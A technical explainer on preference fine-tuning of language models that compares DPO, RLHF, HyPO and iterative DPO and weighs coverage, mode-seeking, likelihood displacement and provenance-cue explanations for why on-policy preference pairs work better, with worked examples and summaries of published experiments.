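# Why preference data sampled from the model being trained works better: coverage, mode-seeking, likelihood displacement and provenance cues

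## On-policy preference pairs and four explanations of why they help

Developers usually finish training a language model with a stage that uses comparisons. They take a prompt, collect two responses to it, and have a person or another model judge which is better. The prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response form a preference pair, and training on many pairs makes responses like the preferred ones more likely.

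People wrote some of the text in preference datasets, and various models wrote much of the rest. A developer can also have the model being trained write both responses in a pair. Researchers call that model the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A pair is on-policy when the current policy wrote both responses.

On-policy pairs often work better than off-policy ones. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration. At every training step, the model being trained wrote two new responses and a larger model picked the better one. Human raters preferred the resulting model's summaries to those of a model trained on a fixed dataset in 63.74% of comparisons, preferred the fixed-dataset model's in 7.69%, and called the rest ties. The two runs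 differed in labelling as well as authorship, though, because people had labelled the fixed dataset and an AI labelled the new pairs.

The reason on-policy pairs help affects the cost of preference data. If a model has to learn from its own responses, every new model needs its own round of generation and labelling, but if the two responses in a pair only need to come from the same model, an old dataset generated by a single model could be reused.

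### Rewards, reward models and RLHF

Most methods assume that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people prefer one response to the other. The usual formula goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% preference, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes nothing. The formula is a simplification because it cannot represent stable cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that human preferences do form such cycles when different attributes decide different comparisons.

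A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers often build it from the language model by adding a layer that outputs a single number, and train it to minimize $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the rejected one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. In the standard recipe, developers first fine-tune a model on good example responses. They then sample pairs from that model, have people label them, and fit the reward model. In the last phase the policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) raises the probability of those that score well. The goal of this phase is

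$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the fixed starting model, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from it. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and because a policy trained without the penalty tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

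KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It has two directions:

$$\text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x) - \log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

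Each sum is an average over responses, weighted by the policy's probabilities in reverse KL and by the reference policy's probabilities in forward KL. RLHF uses reverse KL. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) stress in *The Importance of Online Data* that estimating reverse KL requires new samples from the policy being trained, whereas stored samples from the reference policy are enough to estimate forward KL.

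### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with both the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result, that the policy which maximizes the RLHF objective has the form

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

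where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute in practice. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that depends on the policy alone:

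$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The implicit reward is $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. It is positive when the response is more likely under $\pi_\theta$ than under the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and negative when it is less likely.

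This example uses one preference pair, with invented numbers and $\beta = 0.1$. A model's log-probability for a whole response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so values in the minus fifties are normal.

| Response | Log-probability, reference policy | Log-probability, policy | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −60 | −57 | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 |
| Rejected | −55 | −62 | 0.1 × (−7) = −0.7 |

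The gap is 0.3 − (−0.7) = 1.0, so the loss is −log σ(1.0) ≈ −log 0.731 ≈ 0.313. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693. The loss on this pair has therefore fallen. The policy also now assigns a higher probability to the chosen response than to the rejected one, reversing the reference policy's ordering.

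Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The second term is called the negative gradient. Both terms are weighted by $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$, which is large when the rejected response has the higher implicit reward. In the example, the sigmoid has fallen from 0.5 at the start to σ(−1.0) ≈ 0.27, so this pair now changes the model about half as much.

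Suppose the policy's log-probabilities were −66 and −71 instead. The implicit rewards become −0.6 and −1.6, so the gap is still 1.0 and the loss is still 0.313, but the preferred response is about 400 times less likely than under the reference policy.

The loss does not depend on who wrote the two responses. It uses only the log-probabilities that the policy and the reference policy assign to them, and both models can assign these to any text. In the original recipe, Rafailov and colleagues described sampling both responses from the reference policy, but they also expected people to reuse public datasets. When the model that generated a dataset was unavailable, they advised fine-tuning on the preferred responses first, so that the reference policy would at least resemble the source of the data.

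DPO remains in wide use. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) writes that DPO and its relatives perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning, but he still recommends that most practitioners start with them, using preference data from models.

### Shared generator, own generator, fresh samples

Discussions of on-policy data tend to conflate three properties: both responses come from one generator, that generator is the policy being trained, and the samples are fresh, meaning that the policy has not changed since it generated them. A single-generator pair contains two responses from the same model, whether or not that model is the policy. A mixed-generator pair contains responses from two different models, or from a model and a person.

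| Who wrote the two responses | One generator? | Is it the policy? | Fresh? | On-policy pair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current policy wrote both | yes | yes | yes | **yes** |
| The policy wrote both before training began | yes | an earlier version | no | no |
| One other model wrote both | yes | no | – | no |
| The current policy wrote one, another model the other | no | for one response | for one response | no |
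| Two other models, or a model and a person | no | no | – | no |

Every on-policy pair is a single-generator pair, but a single-generator pair is off-policy if an outdated version of the policy or an unrelated model wrote both responses.

Guo and colleagues made part of this distinction by dividing the mismatch between data and policy into two shifts. The initial shift occurs when the data comes from a model that differs from the starting policy. The gradual shift grows as training changes the policy. Pairs sampled from the policy before training have only the gradual shift, while pairs from another model have both. A reward model does not remove the problem, because it is also trained on stored responses and then has to score responses from a policy that has since changed.

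Neither shift depends on whether the two responses have the same author. Guo et al. and Song et al. both use notation in which the two responses are drawn from a single distribution. That distribution could be a mixture of many models, but the notation does not record which model wrote which response, so an analysis built on it will miss any effect of authorship.

Data can be more or less on-policy, depending on how much the policy has changed since generating it. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, list sample reuse as a separate design choice. REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, uses each response for one update, then discards it. PPO can use a response for several updates, with a safeguard against responses whose probability has changed too much since the policy generated them.

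The pairs in iterative DPO are even less fresh, because it resamples in rounds. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023), each round collects and labels a batch of new pairs, then updates the policy on all the pairs gathered so far, with the reference policy fixed at the initial model. The newest pairs are fresh when a round of training starts but stale by its end, and pairs from earlier rounds are staler still. One option in the algorithm takes the second response of each pair from the reference policy instead of the current policy. The two responses then come from different versions of one model, so the pair also only loosely fits the idea of a shared generator.

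Iterative DPO also tends to use a separate preference model to label the new pairs, which plain DPO does not. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, concluded from controlled experiments that this model is a key factor in why iterative methods perform better. If iterative DPO outperforms DPO on a fixed dataset, the result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of sampling unless the labels in both runs come from the same source.

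Papers use "on-policy" and "online" inconsistently. Many people call samples from the initial policy on-policy, with some justification, since *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) describes generating data close to the starting policy as essentially a copy of the first stage of an online method. But *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) labels such samples off-policy, and *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* applies the same label to training on a model's own earlier output. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) accepts preferences from "the current (or a recent) policy" as online data.

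Other uses of "on-policy" are looser. Lambert explains that the "on-policy" data wanted for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, included some responses from the model in training and others from a larger pool of models. A dataset like that can contain many mixed-generator pairs. *P²-DPO* (2026) counts a response as on-policy if the reference policy gives it more than some small probability, regardless of its source, so even a sentence typed by a person could qualify. A result about "on-policy data" may therefore concern any of several rows of the table, and it helps to check which before drawing conclusions from it.

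### The confound and the four explanations

Suppose a developer replaces a mixed-generator dataset with on-policy pairs and the model improves. The responses now match what the policy produces, but the two responses in each pair also no longer come from different sources.

The second change could matter a good deal. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, independently built preference data in which Qwen 3 32B wrote every preferred response and the far smaller Qwen 3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. In such data, recognizing which model wrote a response is enough to predict its label. That may do little harm here, since the larger model presumably writes better responses, and the theory behind the pairing is that a model learns from this difference. But the policy can lower its loss just as well by picking up the larger model's habits of phrasing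 and layout. Datasets from a mixed pool of models can have a milder form of the same problem. Lambert notes that AI judges tend to favour text that resembles their own, which makes a preferred response slightly more likely to come from the judge's family of models or from a model with a similar style.

Researchers have offered three theoretical accounts of the on-policy advantage, and authorship supplies a simpler one.

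**Coverage.** A fixed dataset compares only some of the responses a policy could produce, and DPO can shift probability onto responses outside the dataset. Song and colleagues express this as a condition on the data, using a coverage coefficient. Pairs sampled from the policy compare responses it is likely to produce.

**Mode-seeking.** Tajwar and colleagues argue that on-policy sampling makes the training objective mode-seeking, meaning that it quickly moves probability onto some of the high-reward responses. Supervised learning on preferred responses instead tries to raise the probability of all of them at once. The benefit of on-policy sampling should be largest when the reference policy rarely produces the best responses.

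**Likelihood displacement.** The DPO loss can improve while the preferred response loses probability, as in the second set of invented numbers. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) studies this effect, called likelihood displacement. The lost probability may go to responses that appear nowhere in the data, which Lambert mentions as a possible reason online methods do better. A policy that keeps generating its own pairs will eventually produce those responses, and a labeller can then reject them.

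**Provenance cues.** When the two responses in a preference pair come from different models, they contain features that reveal which model wrote each one but are unrelated to quality. If these features correlate with the preference labels, a model can learn them instead of quality. When one model wrote both responses, the model being trained can't use authorship to tell the preferred response from the rejected one and has to rely on some other difference.

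More than one of these explanations could be true, but they lead to different predictions about pairs in which one unrelated model wrote both responses. Coverage, mode-seeking and displacement all give reasons to sample from the policy itself, so under those explanations such pairs should lose much of the advantage of on-policy data. If provenance cues fully explain the advantage, such pairs should keep all of it.

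## Coverage of a fixed dataset

DPO and RLHF start from the same objective and should in theory arrive at the same policy, but only under certain conditions. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives DPO by taking a maximum over all possible policies. Song and colleagues point out a more demanding condition, that the implicit reward must be correct for every response to every prompt. A fixed dataset compares only some responses, so training on it can at best make the implicit reward accurate for similar ones. The coverage explanation concerns responses unlike those in the dataset.

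### A response outside the data

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, construct a case with three possible responses. The reference policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ a probability of 0.5 each and never produces $y_3$. The dataset holds a single pair, in which $y_1$ beat $y_2$. Let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities that the trained policy gives to $y_1$ and $y_2$. The implicit rewards are $\beta\log(a/0.5)$ and $\beta\log(b/0.5)$, their gap is $\beta\log(a/b)$, and the DPO loss becomes

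$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The table gives the loss for five policies with $\beta = 0.1$. The numbers for the two partly trained policies are invented.

| Policy | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Partly trained, nothing on $y_3$ | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.490 |
| Partly trained, most on $y_3$ | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.490 |
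| RLHF solution | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Another minimizer of the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

The loss depends on the ratio of $b$ to $a$ and does not involve $y_3$. A policy that answers with $y_3$ nine times out of ten therefore reaches the minimum, even though that response is absent from the data and has zero probability under the reference policy. RLHF cannot produce this policy, because its optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales, so the probability of $y_3$ stays at zero for any finite reward. Xu and colleagues show more generally that every policy RLHF can reach from a dataset also minimizes the DPO loss on that dataset, but that RLHF cannot reach some minimizers of the DPO loss.

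Song and colleagues object that the example is too easy. A loss of exactly zero implies that people always prefer $y_1$, which the Bradley-Terry formula allows only if the reward gap is infinite. The example also lets the learned reward be wrong by any amount. Their own theorems avoid both features.

### Global and local coverage

Let $\mu$ be the distribution that the responses in the dataset come from. The global coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the probability that any policy gives a response and the probability that the data distribution gives it:

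$$C_{\mathrm{glo}} = \max_{\pi}\,\max_{x,y}\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

Song and colleagues credit this condition to Munos and Szepesvári, who used it in 2008 to analyse reinforcement learning. "Any policy" includes one that always gives the response least likely under $\mu$, so the coefficient is one divided by that response's probability under $\mu$. If $\mu$ never produces some response, the coefficient is infinite.

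Local coverage takes the same maximum over fewer policies, namely those whose average reverse KL from the reference policy is at most $\varepsilon$:

$$C_{\varepsilon} = \max_{\pi:\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\,\le\,\varepsilon}\ \max_{x,y}\ \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The denominator is now $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ because Song and colleagues assume throughout that the reference policy generated the data. In the three-response example, the global coefficient is infinite because a policy could choose $y_3$, which has zero probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The local coefficient is at most 2. Any probability on $y_3$ makes the reverse KL infinite, so every policy within the KL limit chooses only $y_1$ or $y_2$, where the ratio can't exceed 1/0.5.

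### Why DPO needs global coverage

Song and colleagues show that when global coverage fails, a small error on responses sampled from the reference policy guarantees nothing about the policy DPO trains. The error here is the mean squared error of DPO's implicit reward, after adjusting for the normalizing constant.

Suppose the same three responses have finite rewards, and the implicit reward is too low by 0.01 for both $y_1$ and $y_2$, with $\beta = 0.1$. The trained policy then gives each of these two responses $e^{-0.01/0.1} \approx 0.905$ times its probability under the optimal policy. Their optimal probabilities add up to 1, so their trained probabilities add up to 0.905, and the remaining 0.095 goes to $y_3$. The reference policy gives $y_3$ a probability of zero, so the reverse KL contains the term $0.095 \times \log(0.095/0)$, which is infinite. The RLHF objective subtracts $\beta$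 times the reverse KL, so the trained policy's value is minus infinity. A smaller error would put less probability on $y_3$, but the value would still be minus infinity.

The infinity comes entirely from the penalty, since rewards are bounded in this setting. The response $y_3$ might even be a good one. The proof shows that DPO can fail to control the distance from the reference policy, because its loss measures that distance only on responses in the data.

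The same problem affects identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO whose squared loss pulls the gap between two log ratios towards a target. Song and colleagues make an even more favourable assumption for IPO, that it finds the exact minimum of its loss over the whole data distribution. With three responses, that minimum fixes the ratio between the probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$ but not their sum, so any amount of probability can again go to $y_3$.

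Global coverage is also sufficient. If $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dpo}}$ is the mean squared error of the implicit reward and $J$ is the value of the RLHF objective, then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}) \le O\big(C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dpo}}}\big)$$

The DPO policy is the best policy for its own implicit reward, so it can fall short under the true reward only because the implicit reward is wrong on responses from the optimal policy or from the DPO policy itself. The training data bound the error on responses from the reference policy. If neither the optimal policy nor the DPO policy makes any response more than $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ times as likely as the reference policy does, the mean squared error on pairs of their responses is at most $C_{\mathrm{glo}}^2$ times as large as on pairs from the reference policy, and the root mean squared error is at most $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$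 times as large.

### Why RLHF needs only local coverage

For RLHF the argument is nearly the same, with one more step at the start. Assume that the reward model's scores always lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. Moving away from the reference policy can then raise the average score by at most $2R'$. A policy that maximizes the RLHF objective never pays more in penalty than it gains in score, so its reverse KL is at most $2R'/\beta$. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ the limit is 20. Since the policy can't leave this region, only the ratios inside it matter, and the bound becomes

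$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{rlhf}}) \le O\big(C_{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{reward}}}\big), \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{reward}}$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses.

The argument depends on the bound on scores, and Song and colleagues concede that RLHF could also train the model to favor $y_3$ if the reward model's scores were unlimited. They defend the assumption by noting that developers routinely clip or normalize rewards during reinforcement learning. DPO has no obvious place to do this, because its implicit reward is a log ratio of probabilities and nothing limits that ratio on responses outside the data.

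In this theorem, RLHF trains its reward model on the same fixed preference dataset that DPO uses, and nobody labels the responses that the policy samples during training. Those samples help because they let the algorithm apply the KL penalty to what the policy currently produces. Raheja and Pochhi's survey restates the theorem differently. It defines partial coverage as coverage of the optimal policy alone, and it attributes the advantage of online methods to their exploring good responses missing from the data. Song and colleagues require coverage of every policy within the KL limit, and their proof does not rely on exploration. They conjecture that covering only the optimal policy would not be enough for RLHF with a KL penalty.

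### HyPO: a penalty on the policy's own samples

If DPO is weak because its penalty applies only to the data, adding a penalty on fresh samples should help. Hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), by Song and colleagues, adds one. Each training step computes the ordinary DPO loss on stored pairs. The policy also generates two new responses to each prompt, and the algorithm lowers the probability of whichever has risen further above its reference probability. The new responses need no labels or reward model.

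The main experiment used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, with two sizes of the open model Pythia. GPT-4 judged 600 summaries. The table gives means over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Model | Method | GPT-4 win rate | Reverse KL from reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.17% (2.5) | 44.90 (1.29) |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.44% (2.39) | 27.07 (2.34) |
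| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.39% (0.4) | 68.95 (3.08) |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.50% (1.89) | 48.98 (4.23) |

HyPO penalizes reverse KL directly, so the fall in reverse KL is expected. The win rates are more informative. The larger model's gain is over three times the larger of the two standard deviations, while the smaller model's is less than twice. Both methods used $\beta = 0.05$, so the results don't show whether DPO with a larger $\beta$ would have done as well. HyPO also took four to five hours to train, compared with one to two for DPO.

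To test general chat, Song and colleagues trained the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct with HyPO and with DPO. HyPO won 30.7% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, DPO 28.4%, and the original model 26.0%. On MT-Bench, which tests multi-turn conversation, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09. But only the HyPO run included a penalty on long responses, so the chat results don't show how much of the difference came from the KL penalty.

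These experiments support the idea that DPO benefits from some control over responses outside its dataset. They don't test on-policy pairs, because both methods learned their preferences from the same stored comparisons. HyPO's win rates on summaries were still below PPO's, and Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better than an implicit one, a possibility their theory doesn't account for.

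### Whether training finds the bad minimizers

The counterexamples prove that some policies that fit the data are bad, but training need not reach them. Suppose a policy stores a separate score for each response and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the three-response example, the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the scores of $y_1$ and $y_2$, so gradient descent never changes the score of $y_3$. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ start with equal scores, plain gradient descent raises one score as much as it lowers the other, and $y_3$ loses probability. With a different starting policy or optimizer, $y_3$ can gain probability.

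A neural network uses the same parameters for all responses, so training on one response can change the probabilities of others. Xu and colleagues trained small networks on a problem with eight prompts and eight responses, using a dataset that covered only some of the prompt-response pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model made similar mistakes on uncovered responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept those mistakes from carrying over to the policy. The experiment shows that this failure can occur in training, but such a small problem is weak evidence of how often it occurs in language models.

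### Finite ratios can still be enormous

A language model also uses a softmax, which gives every response some positive probability, so the ratios and the reverse KL are finite. In practice, the reverse KL is therefore large where the theorem says it is infinite, as with DPO's values of about 45 and 69 in the summarization experiment.

Finite coefficients may still be too large to guarantee anything. If a response has a log-probability of −60 under the reference policy, a policy that always gives that response has a ratio of $e^{60}$, or about $10^{26}$. Local coverage helps little, because with a KL limit of 20, a policy can still put a third of its probability on that response, for a ratio of about $4 \times 10^{25}$. Song and colleagues note that a bounded reverse KL permits exponentially large ratios, so they assume a reasonably small local coefficient instead of deriving one.

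The limit on reward scores protects RLHF better than the KL limit does. With scores between $-R'$ and $R'$, the optimal policy can multiply a response's probability by at most $e^{2R'/\beta}$, however unlikely the response was initially. For $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is about $5 \times 10^8$, which is far below $10^{25}$ but still much too large for a useful bound.

A small average error can therefore ruin either method. Suppose all responses are equally good, and a learned reward is correct for all but one, which it overrates by 1.5. If the reference policy produces that response once in 10,000 samples, the root mean squared error is only 0.015. But with $\beta = 0.1$, the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective for this reward multiplies the response's weight by $e^{15}$, about 3.3 million, and gives it 99.7% of the probability. A reward model can contain such an error just as DPO's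 implicit reward can, so for real language models the sharp separation between the two algorithms becomes a difference of degree. Its size depends on the errors each makes on rare responses.

### Extrapolation beyond the data

Coverage ratios treat each response as unrelated to the others, but networks generalize, so training on a comparison between two responses also changes the scores of similar ones. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and whose reward is a weighted sum of the two features. The weights they print, 10 and 1, make the third response the worst, so the example works only with the weights swapped, which gives rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10.

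The dataset compares only the first two responses, but that is enough for the model to learn that moving half a unit from the first feature to the second adds 4.5 to the reward. The third response is another such step away, so the model correctly infers a reward of 10. Starting from equal probabilities and with $\beta = 1$, DPO's solution gives the third response 98.9%, the second 1.1% and the first about 0.01%. Both responses in the data lose probability, as they should here, because the third has the highest reward. Coverage in such a model requires only that the responses in the data vary in every direction the features allow, even if most responses never appear.

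The inference about the third response is only as reliable as the features. If that response were terrible, the dataset and the trained policy would be exactly the same. For example, if the second feature were length and people preferred a medium answer to a short one, the trained policy would favor a very long answer over both.

Song and colleagues simulated both cases. In one, the rewards of 100 responses were a linear function of 16 features, and the preference pairs came from 50 of the responses. The best response was not among the 50, but DPO and online reinforcement learning both raised its probability. In the other, 500 responses had unrelated rewards, and the pairs covered half of them. DPO increased the average probability of the uncovered half, even though the data gave no information about their quality. Language models lie somewhere between these cases, so the coverage ratio overstates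 the danger where a model generalizes well and is a fair measure of it elsewhere.

### From a claim about algorithms to one about data

Song and colleagues compare two algorithms on one dataset, in which the reference policy generated both responses in every pair. In their proof, DPO therefore fails on pairs sampled from the model that is about to be trained. To draw conclusions about where the responses should come from, one has to keep the algorithm fixed and vary the data distribution $\mu$.

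Xiong and colleagues take part of this step. They let the data come from any policy $\mu$ and ask what DPO would learn from an unlimited number of pairs. The loss then has its minimum where the trained policy matches the optimal policy's probability ratios for all responses that $\mu$ can produce. For responses that $\mu$ never produces, the policy can do anything. DPO therefore reaches the optimal policy only if

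$$\sup_{y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)} < \infty \quad \text{for every prompt } x$$

This condition looks weaker than global coverage because it involves only the optimal policy, but Xiong and colleagues also assume that trained policies put probability only where the optimal policy does. The three-response example satisfies the condition when $\mu$ is the reference policy, yet DPO can fail there. This doesn't contradict their result, because their assumption excludes $y_3$.

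The source of the data matters because real datasets are finite, as Xiong and colleagues note. Any softmax model gives every response some probability, so under their condition an unrelated model would serve as well as the policy itself if the number of pairs were unlimited. Song and colleagues use a result in which the squared error on reward gaps is inversely proportional to the number of pairs. The bound on the policy's shortfall multiplies the square root of that error by the coverage coefficient, so a coefficient ten times larger needs a hundred times as many pairs for the same guarantee.

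The remaining step is to show that pairs from the policy have a smaller coefficient than pairs from elsewhere, both for the optimal policy and for the policies that training reaches. That can't be true in general. Here is a case with invented probabilities for two kinds of response:

| Response | Policy after training | Starting policy | Another model | Ratio, starting policy's data | Ratio, other model's data |
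|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's usual answer | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| The best answer | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 500 | 2.5 |

The policy's own data have the smaller maximum, 500 against 5,000. But if the other model gave the usual answer a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.0001, its maximum would fall to 50 and its data would be the better choice. The policy's own samples cover the responses it already gives, while a stronger model's samples may cover responses the policy should give. As training changes the policy, how well the starting policy's samples cover it also changes, which is a reason to sample again.

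Xu and colleagues tested how a mismatch between policy and data affects DPO, using SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They began with Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on general instructions. After DPO on the stored pairs, 55.4% of its responses were safe. They then tried fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe responses before DPO, which brought the reference policy closer to the data. The safety rate after DPO rose to 71.8%, and the helpfulness score rose from −4.19 to −1.62, though some of the gain in safety may come from imitating safe responses. Next, they sampled new pairs from the fine-tuned model and labelled them with a reward model. The safety rate was 86.7% after one round and 99.9% after three, but helpfulness fell to about −3.3. Dropping the stored pairs whose two responses had the same safety label raised the safety rate to 95.8% without any new samples,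 with a helpfulness score of −2.86. The results fit the idea that mismatch hurts DPO, but changes in labelling and filtering could explain much of them.

Coverage is also a weak reason to avoid mixed-generator pairs. If both responses come independently from a pool of $k$ models in equal shares, the pool gives each response at least $1/k$ of the probability that any one member gives it. The pool's coverage coefficient is therefore at most $k$ times that of its best member. Replacing the policy's own samples with a pool of ten models that includes the policy can worsen the coefficient by at most a factor of ten, but can improve it by many orders of magnitude by adding responses that the policy almost never writes. If a developer replaces such a pool with pairs from one unrelated model and the trained policy improves, better coverage is an unlikely cause.

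## What repeated sampling from the policy adds

The benefit of sampling again as the policy changes depends on where the new labels come from. Human comparisons of the new responses add information that the old dataset lacked, while a reward model trained on that dataset can only apply what it has already learned.

### Why later rounds can teach more

Suppose the starting policy writes a particular good response with probability 0.01. If it writes the two responses in each pair independently, about 2% of pairs (2 × 0.01 × 0.99) compare that response with a different one. If training raises the probability to 0.30, the share rises to 42% (2 × 0.30 × 0.70) in pairs sampled from the updated policy, so the same number of labels covers about 21 times as many of these comparisons.

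*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this effect for DPO. It uses a version of iterative DPO in which the current policy generates both responses and each round trains only on the newest batch. If the batches are large enough, each update brings the policy closer to the optimal policy of the RLHF objective. Policies closer to the optimal one also cover it better, so the next batch gives a smaller error. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle.

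They don't measure coverage with a ratio of response probabilities. They assume that a fixed list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$, the features, describes each response, and that training changes only a list of weights $\theta$:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\theta^\top \phi(x,y)\big)$$

Let $V(\pi)$ be the covariance matrix of the features of the responses that $\pi$ writes to a prompt, averaged over prompts. The coverage coefficient of a sampling policy $\pi$ is

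$$C_{\pi\to\pi^*} = \inf\{\,C > 0 : V(\pi^*) \preceq C\,V(\pi)\,\}$$

The inequality means that the variance under the optimal policy $\pi^*$ is at most $C$ times the variance under $\pi$ in every direction of the feature space. Variance matters because comparing two responses gives information about a feature's weight only if the responses differ in that feature. In the example above, suppose the only feature is 1 for the good response and 0 for all others. Its variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0099 at the start and 0.21 after training. If the optimal policy also gives the good response a probability of 0.30, the coefficient falls from about 21 to 1.

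This coefficient is never larger than the largest ratio of response probabilities, and Kim and colleagues note that it can be much smaller. It therefore avoids some of the extremely large values that make probability ratios uninformative for long responses.

Let $C(r)$ be the worst coefficient of any policy whose weights lie within a distance $r$ of the optimal weights, and let $R$ be an upper limit on the starting policy's distance. If all $n$ pairs come from the starting policy, no learning method, including DPO, can guarantee a squared error in the weights much below $C(R)/n$. If another model wrote the responses, that model's coefficient replaces $C(R)$. With new samples in every round, the squared error after the next round is about $C(r_k)/n$, where $r_k$ is the current error, so the numerator shrinks as the policy improves.

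The table follows these two formulas with all constants set to one, $C(r) = e^{2r}$, $R = 3$ and 200 pairs per round. The values are invented.

| Pairs labelled so far | Error, each batch from the current policy | Error, all pairs from the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 200 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 400 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 600 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 800 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.64 |

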